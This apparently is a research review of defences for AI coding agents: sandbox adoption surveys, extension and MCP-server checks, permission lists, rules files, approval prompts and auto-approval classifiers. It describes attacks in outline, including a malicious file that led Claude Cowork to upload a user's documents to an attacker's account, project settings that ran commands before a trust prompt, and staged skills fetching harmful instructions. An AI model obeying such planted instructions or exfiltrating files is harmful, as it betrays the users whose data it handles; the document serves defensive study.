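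A sandbox needs some openings, and attackers can use them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file could make Cowork use that permitted connection to upload a user's documents to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic then changed the connection to accept only the user's own session key.

### How many developers use a sandbox

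There is very little data on how many developers use sandboxes for their coding agents. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, recruited through professional contacts, a startup community and a university's online forums. Twenty-six (38%) were using a sandbox, seven (10%) had stopped, and 35 (51%) had never used one. About a third of the sample worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may be lower. But 26 respondents used Codex, which starts in a sandbox by default, and some may not have realized they were using one.

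Of the 33 people who had tried a sandbox, seven had stopped using it. Eight of the 33 had trouble with network connections, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Of those who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, so these problems hadn't put them off. About a quarter thought the protection wasn't worth the effort.

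Turning sandboxes on by default would help people who have never thought about them much more than improving the setup process would. The code editor Zed now sandboxes its agent's commands and web requests by default. Barbaste and colleagues read the code of eleven agents and found that five have no built-in sandbox. Prasakis built a sandbox meant to be easier to use and compared its features with those of four others, but did not test whether more developers would use it or keep it on.

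### Checks on extensions

Some agents check an extension before installing or loading it. Barbaste and colleagues describe these designs as of July 2026. The last column gives one example of what each check would not stop.

| Agent | Check | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes | Sorts skills into built-in, trusted and community tiers, scans them before installation and can quarantine them | A skill that passes the scan and later fetches harmful instructions from a web page |
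| OpenClaw | Requires approval for an installation and verifies where the skill came from | A harmful skill from a publisher who is who they claim to be |
| Codex | Asks the developer to approve a plugin that the model wants to install | An MCP server that a skill lists as a requirement, which Codex can install automatically |
| Gemini CLI | Stops a skill's installer from writing files outside the intended folder | Harmful instructions inside that folder |
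| Pi | Loads a project's own skills and extensions only if the developer trusts the folder | Instruction files, which load either way |

Checks like these work only if they run early enough. Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a project folder, but until early 2026 it read some of the project's settings before asking. People reported three ways to exploit this. In the simplest, a stranger's project could run a command as soon as the developer opened it. Claude Code now waits for the answer before reading those settings.

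Most of these checks also happen only once, although an extension can change later. A developer can pin an MCP server that runs on their own machine to a reviewed version, but a remote server can change at any time after approval and gives the developer no version to pin. Mistral Vibe, another of the eleven agents, can install skills from a catalog with numbered versions, so a developer can at least keep a reviewed one. Pinning would not have stopped AIR's staged skill, because only the web page it linked to changed.

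No one seems to have published data on whether any of these checks changes what developers install. A toolmaker could find out by counting how often people cancel an installation after a warning, and how many of the rejected extensions later turned out to be malicious.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit the damage a malicious MCP server can do after a developer installs it. It gives each server a list of permissions, like those of a phone app, and blocks everything else. The researchers generated the lists automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers for review. The developers who replied said 80.9% of the lists they reviewed were correct without changes. The system blocked most of the attacks in a set of malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

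A permission list protects developers without requiring them to notice anything. But a server can still misuse access it legitimately needs. A mail server has to send mail, and the list can't block only the messages that contain stolen files. If the list omits a permission the server needs, the server will fail, and an annoyed developer may respond by allowing everything.

### Instructions, training and clearer prompts

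The cheapest measure is a written rule, such as a line in an instruction file that tells the agent not to install unknown packages. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tests one rules file on four coding agents, in situations that include a planted instruction, a planted package and a destructive shortcut. The file added little to the cost of running Claude Code. But such a rule only influences what the model tries to do, and small tests can't show that it is reliable. An agent that behaved well in all 15 runs of a situation could still have a failure rate of almost one in five.

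In the same test, a blind check rejected all 31 of the automatic checker's raw findings about the agents' messages as false alarms. Anthropic's grading model may be much better, but the comparison would be more convincing if people checked a sample of the sessions it flagged.

There is even less evidence that training developers helps. No published experiment appears to have taught developers to review agents' actions and then measured what they approved. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who know about incidents approve more carefully, so a course that mainly describes the dangers may achieve little. Having developers practice on planted dangerous commands, with immediate feedback, seems more promising but is also untested.

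Approval prompts could at least show developers what a command will do, which the command's text doesn't always reveal. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a developer asks the agent to delete old build files and rebuild the program, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. This is harmless in one project but causes damage in another, where someone has changed what the command does. The prompt shows the same text in both projects, so even a careful reader can't tell the two cases apart.

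The researchers built pairs of tasks, one with a dangerous command and the other with a harmless twin, and tested automatic approvers on them. Approvers that read only the text blocked both kinds of command. Approvers that also received a prediction of the command's effects allowed less harm but made as many mistaken blocks. When the approver received the effects that the researchers had observed, harm and mistaken blocks both decreased, and it blocked only 1% of the harmless twins.

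These approvers were language models, so the result doesn't show that people would do as well. But a list of the files a command will delete is much easier to read than the command.

Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work partway through a task to confirming it only at the end. But people can prefer prompts that don't make them safer, as Yan's participants did when they chose "ask" for most of their standing rules. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone and let developers reject a whole approach as well as a single command. Both ideas respond to problems that developers described, but neither has been tested in an experiment.

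### Whether automatic checks make developers less watchful

Developers may pay less attention once they believe something else is protecting them. Three of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they paid less attention in a sandbox or similar environment. The makers of Pi left out a built-in sandbox partly because a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

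The harm from paying less attention in auto mode depends on how closely a developer was checking actions before. Even if a developer in auto mode stopped paying attention completely, the classifier would catch about 83 of every 100 bad actions, based on Anthropic's figure for real overreach. A developer who approves each action by hand would have to catch more than that to do better, and the paid testers caught about 14 of every 100 dangerous commands. The two figures come from different kinds of action, but the gap is large. Most developers would probably be safer with the classifier even if it made them careless, though those who read everything might not be.

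The objection is stronger for problems that the automatic checks don't cover. Auto mode's classifier skips the agent's edits to the project, so a developer who assumes it has reviewed them may merge changes nobody has read.

If an agent keeps trying something risky, repeated blocks send the decision back to the developer, who may not have read a prompt in weeks. The break might have restored their attention, as research on other warnings suggests, or they might approve at once to get the work moving. OpenAI monitors how often users override Auto-review's refusals, but Trębacz and colleagues give no figures. Those figures would be especially useful alongside a judgment of whether the overridden refusals were right.

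A proper test would randomly assign developers to auto mode or manual approval on their own projects for several months. Researchers would plant harmless imitations of dangerous actions, including some the classifier is known to miss, and count how many each group caught at a prompt, while watching the agent, or in later review. Everyone would then use manual approval for a while, to show whether the auto mode group had become worse at reviewing actions. A company introducing a new default in stages could do much of this with little extra work by randomly choosing which accounts get the default first.
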